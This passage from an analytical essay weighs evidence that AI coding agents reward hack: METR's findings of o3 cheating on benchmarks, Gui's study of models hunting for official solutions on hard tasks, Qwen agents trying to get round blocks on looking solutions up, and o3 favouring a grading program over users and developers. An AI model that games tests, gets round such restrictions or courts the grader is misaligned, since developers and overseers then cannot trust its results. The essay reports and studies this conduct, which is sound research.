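To find cheating, METR examined suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, used another AI model to screen the HCAST runs, and had people review the flagged runs. When METR compared the two methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other had found, so o3 may have cheated more often than METR reported. METR is funded by donations, some of which have come from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. OpenAI helped by running METR's classifier on o3's private reasoning and sharing 25 examples.

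The second study began when Yuntao Gui, who was building training and evaluation environments for coding agents, happened to notice that models given hard tasks went looking for the official solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a follow-up in which each model made three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui had blocked the internet and removed later versions of the code, so there was no solution to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, and these searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Some models searched only the project's history, while others also searched the rest of the computer. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and several from Chinese companies.

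Gui did part of this work as a doctoral candidate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the rest at Logitly, which presumably paid for at least some of it. Because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, the study provides little evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. Someone who builds such environments may also benefit if customers worry about leaky ones.

### Whether the testers were independent

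METR has fairly close ties to the people in this history. It began as a team at ARC, Christiano's organisation, and became independent in 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, was writing for METR by August 2026. METR's findings appeared on LessWrong within four days, as *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025). METR's researchers therefore knew what to look for, and many of their readers expected them to find it. But METR published transcripts that anyone can check, and OpenAI supplied data that made its own product look bad.

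Gui has no known connection to MIRI, was not looking for cheating at first, and reached a conclusion that did not come from Yudkowsky. Gui thinks the models learned a shortcut from training environments that leaked answers, and that it is "not a sign of intelligence". Gui took the term "reward hacking", but not the observation, from the existing literature.

Companies with no obvious ties to MIRI have reported similar behaviour. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes two cases. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some ways of reaching solutions online, and its agents tried to get round the block. Cursor, which makes coding software, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. The reviewer judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. Rogero wrote this review for MIRI, so MIRI gathered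 this evidence but didn't produce it. The review also reprints METR's figures for the different instructions, so treating METR and MIRI as two sources for those figures would count one experiment twice.

METR and Gui used different tasks, mostly different models and different ways of detecting cheating, so a mistake in one study is unlikely to have affected the other. But both counted as cheating some attempts to find answers that weren't there. A critic who thinks a good engineer would look for an existing fix could discount part of both studies for the same reason. Gui tried to answer this objection by counting routine browsing of a project's history as honest.

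There is also evidence that reward hacking depends on circumstances. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found it in all three commercial coding agents they tested, but far more often when the problem was ambiguous. Reward hacking also became less common over time in Anthropic's reasoning models. Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models do it more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general trend from comparisons between models, but cites a suggestive one in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and another model in the family, with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

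People outside the MIRI circle have therefore confirmed that reward hacking happens in advanced systems. But their confirmation adds less here than it would for any other difficulty on the lists, because Kerr, Lenat and the bicycle researchers had already found versions of reward hacking separately. The new results don't show that it will be catastrophic. METR thought the cheating it saw was relatively benign, because the models did it openly and it was usually easy to spot.

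Evidence about the goals that training produces would be more valuable, because agreement on this question comes mostly from people who knew one another's work. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. They trained o3 on statements about what its users, its developers and the grading program each wanted, then examined what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed in 2022 that training a system to maximise reward does not generally make reward its motive. Favouring a grader is not quite the same as wanting reward, but if later experiments give similar results, both men may have been too confident.
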